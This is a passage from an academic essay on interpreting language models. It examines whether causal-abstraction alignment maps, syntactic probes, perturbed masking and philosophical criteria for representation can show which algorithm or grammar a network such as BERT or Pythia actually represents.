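The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for some φ, every such swap makes the network produce the output that the algorithm produces when N changes in the same way. Sutter and colleagues call this version "input-restricted" because the values swapped in must come from actual inputs. Since the match is rarely perfect, researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Distributed alignment search trains φ to raise this score and usually considers only rotations, though the definition doesn't specify what kind of function φ must be.

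### A roundabout algorithm that fits

The theorem states that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction, in this sense, of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- The network is injective at every layer, so different inputs always have different hidden states.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some hidden state would make the remaining layers produce it.
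- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a number of its own, in the right order, with at least one number per layer left over.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The last condition restricts "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model of grammatical agreement counts as a chess program, but it does cover all algorithms that give the same answers, including those that reach them in odd ways.

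Suppose a network's hidden states each consist of two values. The first is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and the second encodes the other noun's number in the same way. The remaining layers produce "rusts" if the first value is negative and "rust" otherwise, so the network uses the subject's number.

Now consider a roundabout algorithm. It checks whether the two nouns match in number, and stores the answer in a variable M. If they match, it gives the verb the number of the *second* noun, and if they don't, the opposite number. It always picks the right verb. We can make it a causal abstraction of the network by giving each sentence a new code in which either number alone identifies the sentence:

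| Sentence begins | Hidden state | Do the nouns match (M)? | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The keys to the cabinet | (1, −1) | no | (1, 1) |
| 2. The key to the cabinet | (−1, −1) | yes | (2, 2) |
| 3. The keys to the cabinets | (1, 1) | yes | (3, 3) |
| 4. The key to the cabinets | (−1, 1) | no | (4, 4) |

We reserve the first number of the code for M. Swapping M from sentence 3 into sentence 1 gives the code (3, 1). According to the roundabout algorithm, the nouns now match and the second noun is singular, so the verb should be "rusts". No sentence has the code (3, 1), so we can choose which hidden state it translates back into. We choose (−5, 0), from which the remaining layers produce "rusts". Swapping M from sentence 4 instead gives (4, 1), for which the algorithm predicts "rust", so we translate that code into (5, 0). There are twelve such mixed codes, and we give each its own unused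 hidden state with the right sign. The rest of the map can be any one-to-one function.

The proof by Sutter and colleagues does this layer by layer, for infinitely many inputs. It works because there are only countably many inputs and swaps but uncountably many hidden states that lead to a given output, so there is always an unused one.

We had to know the roundabout algorithm's answer in advance to choose (−5, 0). The network has a different state for each sentence and responds to the sign of one number, but whoever builds the map runs the algorithm. The test therefore has the same problem as a probe that contains a parser.

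### Swaps in networks that have learned nothing

The proof that such maps exist might not matter in practice if nobody could find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing power. The weakest leaves the hidden states as they are, the next is linear, and the strongest are reversible neural networks of up to ten layers.

One task was to decide whether the first two of four short vectors are equal if and only if the last two are. A small network learned this almost perfectly. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results fitted the first layers better than the third. Earlier researchers had taken this difference as evidence of where the network performs each step. With the reversible networks, the fit was nearly perfect at every layer. When the small network had random weights, the most powerful map still reached over 80% accuracy,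 where guessing would score about 50%.

The maps failed for one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first vector and computes everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. However, the reversible network could fit it with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, so it probably failed because the map was too small to fit the 1.28 million examples of the full training set.

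The second task used language models. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse order, and it picks the name accordingly. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters:

- In models with random weights, the strongest maps reached 100% accuracy at every size.
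- The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learned the task, yet the algorithm could be aligned with them too, though less accurately than with their untrained versions.
- The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was close to perfect at every step, including the start. As training went on, maps of one or two layers became sufficient.
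- A linear map came close to perfect only at the end of training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task. But the proof needs that condition only for hidden states that the network reaches by itself. A swap between two different sentences normally creates a state that the network never reaches by itself, and for that state the map can supply the right answer, so a model can fail at a task and still pass the test for the algorithm that solves it.

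The usual check on a liberal reading is to compare trained with untrained models. This comparison therefore shows that the unrestricted test is uninformative but doesn't repair it, because if both models score 100%, there is no gap to interpret.

### Several explanations of one network

According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that several algorithms can align with one network, and that a single algorithm can align with different parts of it. The toy network has both a direct and a roundabout explanation. The two explanations predict opposite results for a swap from sentence 3 into sentence 1, because the subject's number stays plural while M changes from "no" to "yes". Each prediction comes true under its own map.

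Both results can be true, because the two maps define different changes to the hidden state. But this undermines the way researchers want to use such results. Suppose the network writes "The keys to the cabinet rusts". According to the direct algorithm, it got the number of the subject wrong. According to the roundabout one, it may have got that right and made its mistake when comparing the nouns, so someone who wants to repair the error has two places to look.

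### Putnam's and Searle's argument

Philosophers of mind faced a similar problem in asking when a physical system carries out a computation. An early answer required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which their steps line up. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this is far too easy to satisfy. Suppose an automaton passes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock is never in exactly the same microscopic state twice, so we can label its states in seconds 1 and 3 "A" and those in seconds 2 and 4 "B", and on the early answer the rock has then run the automaton.

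David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also hold in counterfactual cases. If the automaton would go from A to B whenever it is in A, the same must be true of the rock, even in circumstances that never arose. He also required the computation's state to have several components, each realized by a separate part of the system, and the parts to affect one another as the components do in the computation. Our labels for the rock meet neither requirement.

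In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) call the new theorem an even stronger triviality argument. Like the old argument, it depends almost entirely on the mapping and requires little more of the system than distinct states. The network has distinct states because it is injective, as the rock does because it never repeats a state.

The labels for the rock cover one stretch of its history, whereas an alignment map has to give the right output for every input and every swap. The theorem therefore satisfies Chalmers's demand for counterfactuals. The map also assigns separate numbers to separate variables, so his demand for parts blocks the theorem only if "parts" means parts of the network as we find it, such as neurons, and not parts of a recoded list. Chalmers's requirement, as Geiger and colleagues present it, does not specify what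 counts as a suitable part.

The new argument also proves less than Putnam's and Searle's in one respect. They concluded that ordinary objects carry out computations they have nothing to do with, but the theorem requires a network that already gives the algorithm's answers, so a rock would not qualify. Swaps through an alignment map also steer the network's output, whereas relabelling a rock leaves it unchanged.

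### Only linear maps

The obvious way out is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers do. In the toy network this gives the right verdict. A swap from sentence 3 into sentence 1 along a direction (a₁, a₂) of length 1 changes the first number of the hidden state from 1 to

1 + 2a₁a₂

The product a₁a₂ is never below −1/2, so the result is never negative and the verb stays "rust". The roundabout algorithm predicts "rusts", so it fails the test. The direct algorithm passes with the direction (1, 0).

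However, the assumption that networks encode information linearly may be false. Sutter and colleagues cite the non-linear structural probe of 2021, which recovered trees better than a linear one with the same number of parameters, as evidence that models encode syntax non-linearly. They also cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. If a model encoded the subject's number like this, a search limited to linear maps would miss it, but without that limit nobody has a principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. This is the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

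Geiger and colleagues think the case against linear maps is weaker for language models. They know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear representation. The non-linear probe doesn't refute them, since probing shows what can be decoded, not what the model uses. The best-known geometric example, the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, doesn't refute them either. A circle lies in a plane, so a linear map that reserves two entries for the day could still swap the day. But the absence of counterexamples is weak evidence, because nearly everyone has searched with linear maps.

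Linear maps can give misleading results too. Arora and colleagues showed that they can find effects in untrained models. In the mango experiment, a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues suggest that such a map may itself "learn the task". They are inclined to believe the linear results are closer to the truth, because these follow the model's progress during training, but they admit they cannot justify this formally.

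### Charging for complexity

In the mango experiment, the trained 410-million-parameter model needs only a shallow map, while its untrained copy needs a deep one. As a compromise, one could therefore say that a model implements an algorithm to the extent that a simple map suffices. This criterion would make the claim sensitive to training, and it resembles the description lengths that Voita and Titov used for probes.

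The measured complexity of a map also depends on the family of functions in which we write it, and counting the layers of a reversible network is as arbitrary as counting the layers of a probe. Sutter and colleagues remark that researchers never settled the corresponding debate about probes. Another problem is that, in their experiments, the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models were harder to align than their untrained versions, possibly because their hidden states crowd into a few directions late in training. A measure based on the map alone would therefore rank a network that has learned nothing above one that has learned some English. That ranking might be right for this task, which neither network can do, but it would not measure how much of the algorithm either had acquired.

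### New inputs

A map that contains the answers should fail on inputs its builder hadn't considered. Our table covers four sentences, and nothing in it determines the code for "The doors of the house". Sutter and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training the map for the mango sentences on one set of names and testing it on another, where its accuracy was low. They conclude that generalization should be central to such analyses.

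Unseen examples are too easy a test if they come from the same distribution as the training examples. The main experiments used such examples, and the maps handled them well even in random networks. Changing the vocabulary was enough to make the map fail here. For syntax, one would also want to change the construction, as Boguraev and colleagues did when they applied a direction learned on one type of filler-gap sentence to other types.

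Geiger and colleagues accept a minimal notion of implementation, on which every suitable network implements every suitable algorithm, because an alignment map does let researchers control the output and work out what would have happened otherwise, as a causal explanation should. But they argue that not all such explanations are good, because some don't generalize. Researchers observe a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is useless for that.

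They illustrate this with a child who has learned to judge whether two shapes match in the same way as two facial expressions do. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, we should say that the child's internal state represented at most sameness of expression, not sameness in general. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira.

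Geiger and colleagues require that a representation carry information, that the system use it, and that it can be wrong. But suppose a model gets agreement right except after one unusual noun. An algorithm with that exception written into it fits the model perfectly, and under that algorithm the model never errs. To say that the model misrepresented the subject's number, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that simpler algorithms may predict better or describe a standard towards which the system corrects itself. That is plausible, but it means that swaps alone cannot show that a model has made a mistake about the subject, since the answer also depends on which algorithm we had reason to favour.

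In the experiments, reversible networks of several layers learned the required maps well for every algorithm except the one that copies the first vector. Geiger and colleagues also take some comfort from these experiments, writing that even such networks could not learn the maps, but that is true only of that one algorithm.

### Testing what the model learns together

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, claim to escape the dilemma. They describe linear alignment search as both too expressive, since it finds structure in untrained models, and not expressive enough, since it misses non-linear structure. Loosening or tightening the map makes one of these problems worse. They therefore drop the map and treat representations as "conduits for learning". If a model uses the same representation in many sentences, changing that representation by training on one sentence should also affect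 the others.

To test this, they train a model for a few steps on a single altered example, such as "A glam quacks" in place of "A duck quacks". They then measure how much this raises the odds of "glam" against "duck" in other sentences, for instance whether the odds rise more where "duck" means the bird than where it means the food. For the running example, one could train a decoder to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with an invented verb. If that verb then became more likely after "The doors of the houses", which shares only the plural subject, than after "The door of the house", which shares only the singular nearest noun, the model would be generalizing by subject and not by the nearest noun.

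One of their experiments concerned the suffix "-er", which forms nouns from verbs ("teacher") and comparatives from adjectives ("taller"). They scored how well the spread of a change separated the two uses, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Five trained models scored between 0.74 and 0.89, and the same models with random weights scored between 0.51 and 0.54. In the untrained models, changes spread only between words that shared tokens. Similarity between hidden states, measured at the best layer, separated the uses slightly better than the spread of a change in three trained models and clearly better in two. They note that similarity is only correlational evidence, and that choosing the best layer after seeing the scores favours it.

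The method passes the check that the unrestricted swap fails, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses no map. It is less clear whether the method solves the same problem. It changes the model's weights, so it provides evidence about how the model would learn from a new example, while the claim under test is about the states from which the model computes its next word. How the model learns and how it computes its next word are probably related, since gradient descent changes the weights that a prediction depends on. But if a change spreads from one sentence to another, that shows only that the model treats the two sentences alike in some respect. The experimenter has to choose the comparison sentences well to work out which respect, and the result does not identify a state with the content "'keys' is the subject".

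## Which grammar, if any, is the model representing?

Several grammars can fit one speaker, just as several algorithms can align with one network. Two grammars may accept exactly the same sentences but assign them different trees, so what the speaker says is no evidence for one over the other. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) asked what could then make one of them the speaker's own grammar.

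### Fitting and guiding

Quine imagines boys at two schools in Denmark. One school teaches English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, the other from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen, and the two grammars allow the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's English because both describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who were taught it. Guiding is causal, and Quine thinks a rule can guide only someone who knows it and can state it. Native speakers mostly can't state the rules of English, so on his view both grammars fit them and neither guides them.

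Chomsky's linguistics needs something in between, namely rules that speakers follow without being able to state them. One of two equivalent grammars would then be right and the other wrong. Quine's schematic case is a sentence ABC that one grammar divides into AB and C and the other into A and BC. The subject of the running sentence is a real example:

[NP [NP The keys] [PP to the cabinet]]

[NP The [N′ keys [PP to the cabinet]]]

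One bracketing of "the keys to the cabinet" joins "the" to "keys" and then adds the prepositional phrase. The other, which many linguists prefer, first builds "keys to the cabinet" (an N′, or noun phrase still lacking its determiner) and then adds "the". Both produce the same string. Asking native speakers which division is correct doesn't help, because linguists themselves are still looking for a test that would settle the question. Quine thought that speakers' readiness to accept certain transformations or inferences might provide such a test, and he wanted linguists to say what would count as one.

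Chomsky answered that in every empirical science, finite evidence fits more than one theory. Physicists in this position look for more evidence rather than conclude that there is nothing to be right about. Linguists can do the same by studying how people process sentences or how children learn language. They can also use evidence from other languages, because if all children start from the same initial state, a fact about Japanese can bear on the grammar of English.

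The first half of this answer is stronger for language models than for people, because researchers can inspect and alter every hidden state. The second half is weaker, since nobody has shown that two models with different architectures and training texts start from anything like a common grammar, and evidence about BERT may therefore not apply to Llama. Evidence from inside the network also faces Quine's problem, because a theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that a sufficiently flexible alignment map will fit the hidden states to either grammar.

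Quine's strict criterion, that whoever is guided by a rule must be able to state it, gives odd results here. A recent model can state the rules of both grammars when asked, so it meets this condition for both at once. This leaves open whether either grammar influences the model's ordinary sentences.

### One phrase, two dependency trees

Dependency trees can't distinguish the two bracketings of "the keys to the cabinet", because in both "keys" is the main word and "the" depends on it. But dependency grammarians have rival formats. Universal Dependencies (UD) attaches a preposition to its noun, whereas Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a variant from 2018, attaches the noun to its preposition.

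| Word | Depends on, in UD | Depends on, in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| The | keys | keys |
| keys | rust | rust |
| to | cabinet | keys |
| the | cabinet | cabinet |
| cabinet | keys | to |
| rust | nothing | nothing |

"Cabinet" is one link from "keys" in UD and two links away in SUD, where the path goes through "to". Both formats make "keys" the subject of "rust", so no experiment on agreement in this sentence can distinguish the two formats.

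A probe may not be able to tell whether a model represents UD or SUD trees. SUD treebanks are typically conversions of UD treebanks, so a hidden state that determines one tree usually determines the other. Restricting the probe to a single matrix need not help. In the hand-built positions that fit the UD tree perfectly, "cabinet" is at (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) and the second "the" at (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). A matrix can replace the fourth entry of every position with the third entry minus the fourth. This moves "to" to (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), "cabinet" to (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) and "the" to (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), while the other three words stay put. The squared distances then match the SUD tree exactly. If a model reserved such a pair of entries for every prepositional phrase, one matrix would recover perfect UD trees from its states and another would recover perfect SUD trees. The two trees would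 then be alternative descriptions of the same states, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings are of the same temperature.

The formats make different predictions about a model only if we assume something about what the links do. For example, if information travels along the links, SUD implies that "cabinet" affects "keys" through "to", while UD implies that "cabinet" affects "keys" directly.

### Thirteen languages

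With real hidden states, unlike the hand-built ones, a probe may fit one format better than the other. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, measured this for multilingual BERT and for single-language versions of ELMo. They fitted the structural probe and its companion depth probe to each layer in thirteen languages, once with UD trees and once with SUD trees. To get directed trees, they allowed links only from the shallower of two words to the deeper one and chose the tree with the smallest total distance.

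UD scored higher than SUD on the percentage of words attached to the correct head. In BERT the lead appeared at layer 3 and reached 3 points at layer 7. It was 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. UD led by more than 10 points in Italian and Japanese, the results leaned towards SUD in Basque, and neither format had a clear lead in Finnish, Korean or Turkish. Even by this measure, then, which format multilingual BERT prefers depends on the language.

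Kulmizev and colleagues traced most of the difference to the shape of the trees. Routing links through prepositions and auxiliary verbs makes a tree taller, as in the running sentence, where the longest path down from the root has three links in UD and four in SUD. These are some of the average heights in their treebanks:

| Language | Height in UD | Height in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 4.40 | 8.18 |
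| Italian | 4.21 | 6.28 |
| English | 3.48 | 5.11 |
| Korean | 3.86 | 4.07 |
| Turkish | 3.01 | 3.37 |

Across the thirteen languages, the more height a language gained in SUD, the larger the lead of UD, with a correlation of 0.82.

This may be because the models arrange words in flat structures that link content words directly, or it may be an effect of the probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested structural probes on constructed sentences and found that the probes get worse with depth. A probe that handles deep links badly will do better on whichever format has fewer of them.

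To check whether SUD is simply harder to learn, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on top of BERT, and these scored about the same on both formats, 89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD. This shows that SUD trees aren't harder for every learner. They could still be harder for the probe, which can train only its own matrices, while a full parser can also adjust BERT's weights. A more direct control would be to fit the same probes to an untrained network. If SUD trailed by as much there, the gap would have nothing to do with what BERT learned.

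A lead for UD is evidence against the specific hypothesis that these models arrange their hidden states so that squared distances under a matrix follow the SUD tree and not the UD tree. But it doesn't show that the models represent UD. At BERT's best layers, the probe's error rate was much larger than the gap of a few points between the formats, and a third format that nobody annotated might have fitted better than both.

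### Structure and the means that express it

The choice between UD and SUD depends partly on what a tree is for. Kulmizev and Nivre (2022), in *Schrödinger's tree*, distinguish *syntactic structure*, the abstract hierarchy that constrains how the meanings of words combine, from *coding properties*, the devices a language uses to signal that structure, such as word order, function words and inflection. Their example is a sentence about a dog chasing a cat from a room. In English, word order marks the dog as subject and the cat as object, and the preposition "from" introduces the room. In Finnish, case endings mark all three, and "from the room" is the single word *huoneesta*. Most linguists would still say the two sentences have similar structures.

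The running sentence works the same way. Its Finnish counterpart is *Kaapin avaimet ruostuvat*, roughly "cabinet's keys rust". It has no preposition, so "cabinet" depends directly on "keys" in both UD and SUD. The two formats differ only on the English version, because English marks the relation with a separate word. UD is designed to keep the analyses of the two languages parallel, while SUD is designed to show the surface difference. This may also explain why the probes showed no clear preference between the formats for Finnish, which has few prepositions.

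The distinction also affects how to interpret the agreement experiments. Agreement is a coding property, and it is absent from "The keys to the cabinet rusted", where the verb would have the same form for one key or many, but "keys" is still the subject. If a researcher swaps the number of "keys" in the model's internal state and "rust" changes to "rusts", that state controls how the subject relation is coded. A state for the relation itself would have to affect the model's output in the past tense too, for example by changing what the model goes on to describe as rusty.

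Coding properties don't fully determine the structure either. Kulmizev and Nivre note that "from the room" could also describe the cat, though readers rarely take it that way. Linguists also disagree about what kind of object the structure is. Some traditions use phrases, some use dependencies, and categorial grammar uses combinations of functions. Converting between these frameworks usually relies on heuristics and loses information. For example, the two bracketings of "the keys to the cabinet" become the same dependency tree.

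*Your Theory Is Wrong* compares models with three more frameworks: Lexical-Functional Grammar, Categorial Grammar and Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar. It builds one graph from a model's vectors and another from a formal description of each framework, then looks for overlap. No framework fully matched the models, which the paper treats as a reason to question the existing theories. But the theories are about human speakers, so a mismatch with a model refutes them only if the model is a good guide to speakers. The mismatch may also come from the method of turning vectors into a graph.

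### Trees without annotators

All these comparisons begin with a format that linguists chose. Another approach is to derive the tree from the model. Millière describes several such *parameter-free* methods, which don't involve training a probe. Some infer dependencies from a model's attention weights. Another, from neuroscience, compares the similarities among hidden states with those that a linguistic hypothesis predicts.

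The method that bears most directly on grammar formats is *perturbed masking*, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, devised for BERT. It measures how much each word affects BERT's guess about each other word. To find the effect of "cabinet" on "keys" in the running sentence, one would proceed as follows:

1. Replace "keys" with BERT's blank symbol and record the hidden state h at that position.
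2. Blank out "cabinet" as well and record the new hidden state h′ at the same position.
3. Take the distance between h and h′ as the impact of "cabinet" on "keys".

A six-word sentence has thirty such numbers, because the impact of "cabinet" on "keys" may differ from that of "keys" on "cabinet". A standard parsing algorithm then finds the tree whose links have the largest total impact. Wu and colleagues took only the root of each sentence from the annotators, and they gave it to the baselines too.

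They compared the results with UD annotations of 1,000 English sentences. The strictest of the three scores in the table counts a word as correct only if it is assigned the right head. The second ignores the direction of links. The third, called neutral edge direction, also counts the head of a word's head as correct, so that a parser isn't penalized merely for following a different convention.

| Source of the tree | Correct head (%) | Ignoring direction (%) | Neutral edge direction (%) |
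|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed masking on BERT | 41.7 | 52.1 | 69.6 |
| Each word depends on the next | 35.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 |

A BERT with random weights got 10.2% of heads right, so training clearly matters. But trained BERT beats a rule based only on the fact that heads often follow their dependents in English by less than 7 points on the strict score, and by 28 points on the most lenient one. Wu and colleagues concede that most of the relations BERT gets right are simple and local.

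If we grade the running sentence's SUD tree against its UD tree, only three of the five words below the root have the correct head (60%). Ignoring direction, four of the five links match (80%). Under neutral edge direction, the lenient score, the SUD tree gets 100%, because "keys" is the UD grandparent of "to" and the link between "cabinet" and "to" is only reversed. Part of BERT's gain on this score may therefore reflect a different but respectable convention. For example, in "It closed on Sunday", Wu and colleagues' method makes "on" the head of the phrase, while the UD annotation has "Sunday" as the head.

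They conclude that BERT has learned its own syntax without copying a human design. The example only weakly supports this, because SUD and at least one older human scheme also make "on" the head. It also points the opposite way from the structural probe result, which was that multilingual BERT fits UD better than SUD. One phrase in one model can't outweigh results from thirteen treebanks, but it does suggest that which grammar a model seems to represent depends on the method used to test it.

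Perturbed masking needs no trained probe, but its results still depend on the researchers' choices. When Wu and colleagues replaced the distance between hidden states with the change in the probability of the right word, the strict score fell from 41.7% to 34.1%, below the next-word rule. A different tree-building algorithm gave 33.2%. Such algorithms also return a tree for any table of numbers, even random ones, so the fact that the output is a tree isn't evidence about BERT. And one word can affect the prediction of another for reasons that have little to do with grammar. For example, "cabinet" makes "keys" more likely because cabinets have locks.

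The method can also recover phrases by splitting a sentence wherever words on the same side affect one another strongly and words on opposite sides affect one another weakly. On the usual test section of the Penn Treebank, the resulting phrases matched the annotated ones with a score of 42.1, compared with 39.8 for always splitting off the first word. The method did much better than that rule on noun phrases and worse on subordinate clauses. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, reports that the method reveals "rich syntactic structures" in BERT, which is a much stronger claim than these margins support.

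### Structures with no name in linguistics

A mismatch like the one over "on Sunday" is mild, since another human grammar accounts for it. Buder-Gröndahl (2024) found more troubling ones when he extended perturbed masking on BERT and compared the resulting trees with UD for English. Several major discrepancies had no counterpart in linguistic theory, so we can't explain them by saying that BERT follows a rival school. These cases are why he doubts that human grammar is a suitable analogy for BERT.

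The scores of Wu and colleagues give a rough idea of how many such cases there could be. About 58% of the heads in their trees differ from UD. Roughly half of these differences disappear under neutral edge direction, which also accepts a link from a word to its UD head's head or to one of its own dependents. That leaves about 30% of words attached to something else. Some of these links will be noise from the masking or the tree-building, since the method produces a tree whether or not there is any structure to find. A stray link shows that BERT has a structure unknown to linguists only if it recurs in a regular pattern and still appears under a different distance measure or algorithm.

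If some do survive, analysts have to decide how to describe them. Buder-Gröndahl, whose six readings of "linguistic representation" made him doubt the usual vocabulary, proposes describing a model in its own terms first and only then asking whether any linguistic concept applies. A concept that starts from the model cannot build in the annotators' answer, as a probe can. This approach also avoids mistaking a grammar that fits the model for one that guides it, which is easy to do because, by Quine's argument, a borrowed grammar will nearly always fit to some degree.

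Futrell and Mahowald argue that anyone who wants to understand how language works, in a brain or a language model, must in practice use the constructs of linguistic theory "or else reinvent them". They see the alternative as pessimism about whether anyone can explain complex behaviour at all. Their example of this pessimism is Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, engineers would have solved that problem long ago.

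Perturbed masking trains no probe, but it assumes that the units are words, that each word has one head, and that the links form a tree, all of which are ideas from linguistics. An analyst who dropped these assumptions would have only a table of how much each token influences the others. Saying anything general about that table would require grouping the tokens, and the groups that best predicted the influences might well be nouns, verbs and prepositions.

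Reinventing a concept can still be useful. If "preposition" emerged from BERT's own pattern of influences, that would be evidence about BERT, unlike the annotators' label. The reinvented concept might also be slightly different. For instance, a description, in the model's own terms, of how it handles filler-gap sentences would have to include the difference between animate and inanimate fillers that Boguraev and colleagues found. But they found this difference by starting from the linguists' category and checking where it failed to predict the model's behaviour. Without that category, it is hard to see why they would have compared clefts with relative clauses.

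## What would a reading that evidence can decide require?

Suppose researchers agree on a grammar and want to know whether a model represents "keys" as the subject of the running sentence. Evidence can decide this only if some possible findings about the model would count for the claim and others would count against it. Philosophers have proposed several readings of "represents" that might meet this condition, most of them with brains and animals in mind. For each reading, we can ask which cases it excludes that the liberal reading allows, which cases it allows that the strict reading excludes, and what would refute the claim.

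### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of hidden states represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- *Information:* the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use:* the system uses this information to perform a task.
- *Misrepresentation:* a state in the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

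She turns each criterion into a test. A pattern carries information about a property if a probe can use it to predict the property in sentences the probe was not fitted to. To test for use, the experimenter changes a hidden state so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give much the same results. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in the expected way.

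Harding's example is "The man with the children … at us", where BERT fills the gap and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Blurring the subject's number should make the two about equally likely. But if the same change also turned the sentence's dependency parse into nonsense, the result would not show that BERT had relied on number. One of her referees added a case in which a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". Blurring the number should bring both to about 50%. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were" instead, the change in its output is not evidence about number.

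To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter takes a sentence that the model gets wrong and changes the model's internal state so that the probes give the right answer. For example, if the model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "rusts", the experimenter shifts the state for "keys" towards "plural". If "rust" then becomes more likely, that state had misrepresented the number. If it doesn't, the mistake came from somewhere else.

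These criteria exclude much that the liberal reading allows. By Harding's standard, for example, BERT's state for a noun at layer 10 doesn't represent number for the purpose of agreement, because erasing number there has no effect on the verb. An untrained network also fails, because it has no performance to damage. Unlike the strict reading, the criteria don't require separate symbols, and a single direction in a vector could meet all three. To refute the claim that a model represents number for agreement, one would show that it still picks the right verb after number has been erased everywhere probes can find it.

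The test for use depends on which probes the experimenter considers. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read a state, so Harding asks that the intervention make *every* successful probe of a plausible kind less certain. If any function counted as plausible, no intervention could qualify. For any altered state, we could take a successful probe and change its answer for that one state to a confident "plural". The new probe would still do well on ordinary sentences, and the intervention would not have made it less certain. Harding suggests admitting only linear probes that are no larger than they need to be. She considers both limits provisional and the full list of constraints an open problem. An experiment can show that such a limit is wrong. If a model plainly keeps track of number, and blurring number for linear probes does not affect its behavior, the model must be reading number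 in some other way.

In practice, an experimenter can train only a few probes and control for only a few other properties. Harding therefore treats support for a claim as a matter of degree. She also allows that when nobody can vary two properties separately, there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

### Yetman's objections

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts the information criterion and something close to the use criterion, but objects to tying representation to a task and to requiring misrepresentation. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it would persist through small changes in circumstances.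 The last condition limits what a state can represent. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing works as well as about the streets, but only the information about the streets helps its owner get around.

The map example also supports the objection to defining representation relative to a task. Someone with a map of Toronto can use it to get from any point in the city to any other, so saying that the map represents the streets *for the task of walking from Union Station to the Eaton Centre* explains too little. Similarly, a state that holds the grammatical number of "keys" should affect not only the verb but also whether the model later writes "they" or "it" and how it translates the sentence.

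Harding could reply that a language model has only one task in training, predicting the next token, and that choosing verbs and choosing pronouns are both parts of it. How broad her criteria are would then depend on which sentences the experimenter picks. The objection is still useful as advice about which sentences to pick, since a state that meets the criteria on agreement alone might have a much cruder function.

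Yetman argues against the misrepresentation criterion on the grounds that correct representation needn't explain success and incorrect representation needn't explain failure. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do fine as long as they stay on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets conditions for counting a model's states as beliefs, also calls Harding's third criterion redundant for its purposes.

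The examples show that an error in a representation need not cause an error in behaviour. They don't show that something could represent without being able to be wrong, and the second example depends on a map that is wrong about most of the city. The possibility of error may not need to be a separate criterion, because if a state carries imperfect information about a feature and the system relies on it, the state will sometimes indicate the feature when it is absent. But anyone who wants to say that a model took "cabinet" for the subject still needs that criterion.

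The two accounts can disagree about a model, such as a decoder that tracks the subject's number perfectly but always chooses the wrong verb form. If we corrupt the number information, the decoder chooses correctly half the time. It therefore fails Harding's test for use, which requires performance to get worse. But it meets Yetman's conditions for representing number, because its behaviour depends robustly on number. Yetman's verdict seems better here. The test for use should be whether the output changes as the content predicts, not only whether it gets worse.

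Yetman's conditions also pose a difficulty, because they are jointly sufficient but Yetman stays neutral on whether they are necessary. A model that fails one of them might therefore still represent something. Harding likewise calls her criteria building blocks rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, though she thinks researchers could treat them as necessary and sufficient in practice. Evidence can refute a claim only if researchers treat the conditions this way and commit in advance to withdrawing the claim if one fails.

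### Explaining success

Harding's criteria draw partly on a 2018 account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, which ties a representation's content to the system's success. As Harding summarises it, a component represents a property if it carries correlational information about that property and this information helps to explain how the system performs a *task function*. A task function is something the system does robustly and that learning or selection has stabilised. For a language model, the obvious candidate is predicting the next token, which training stabilises.

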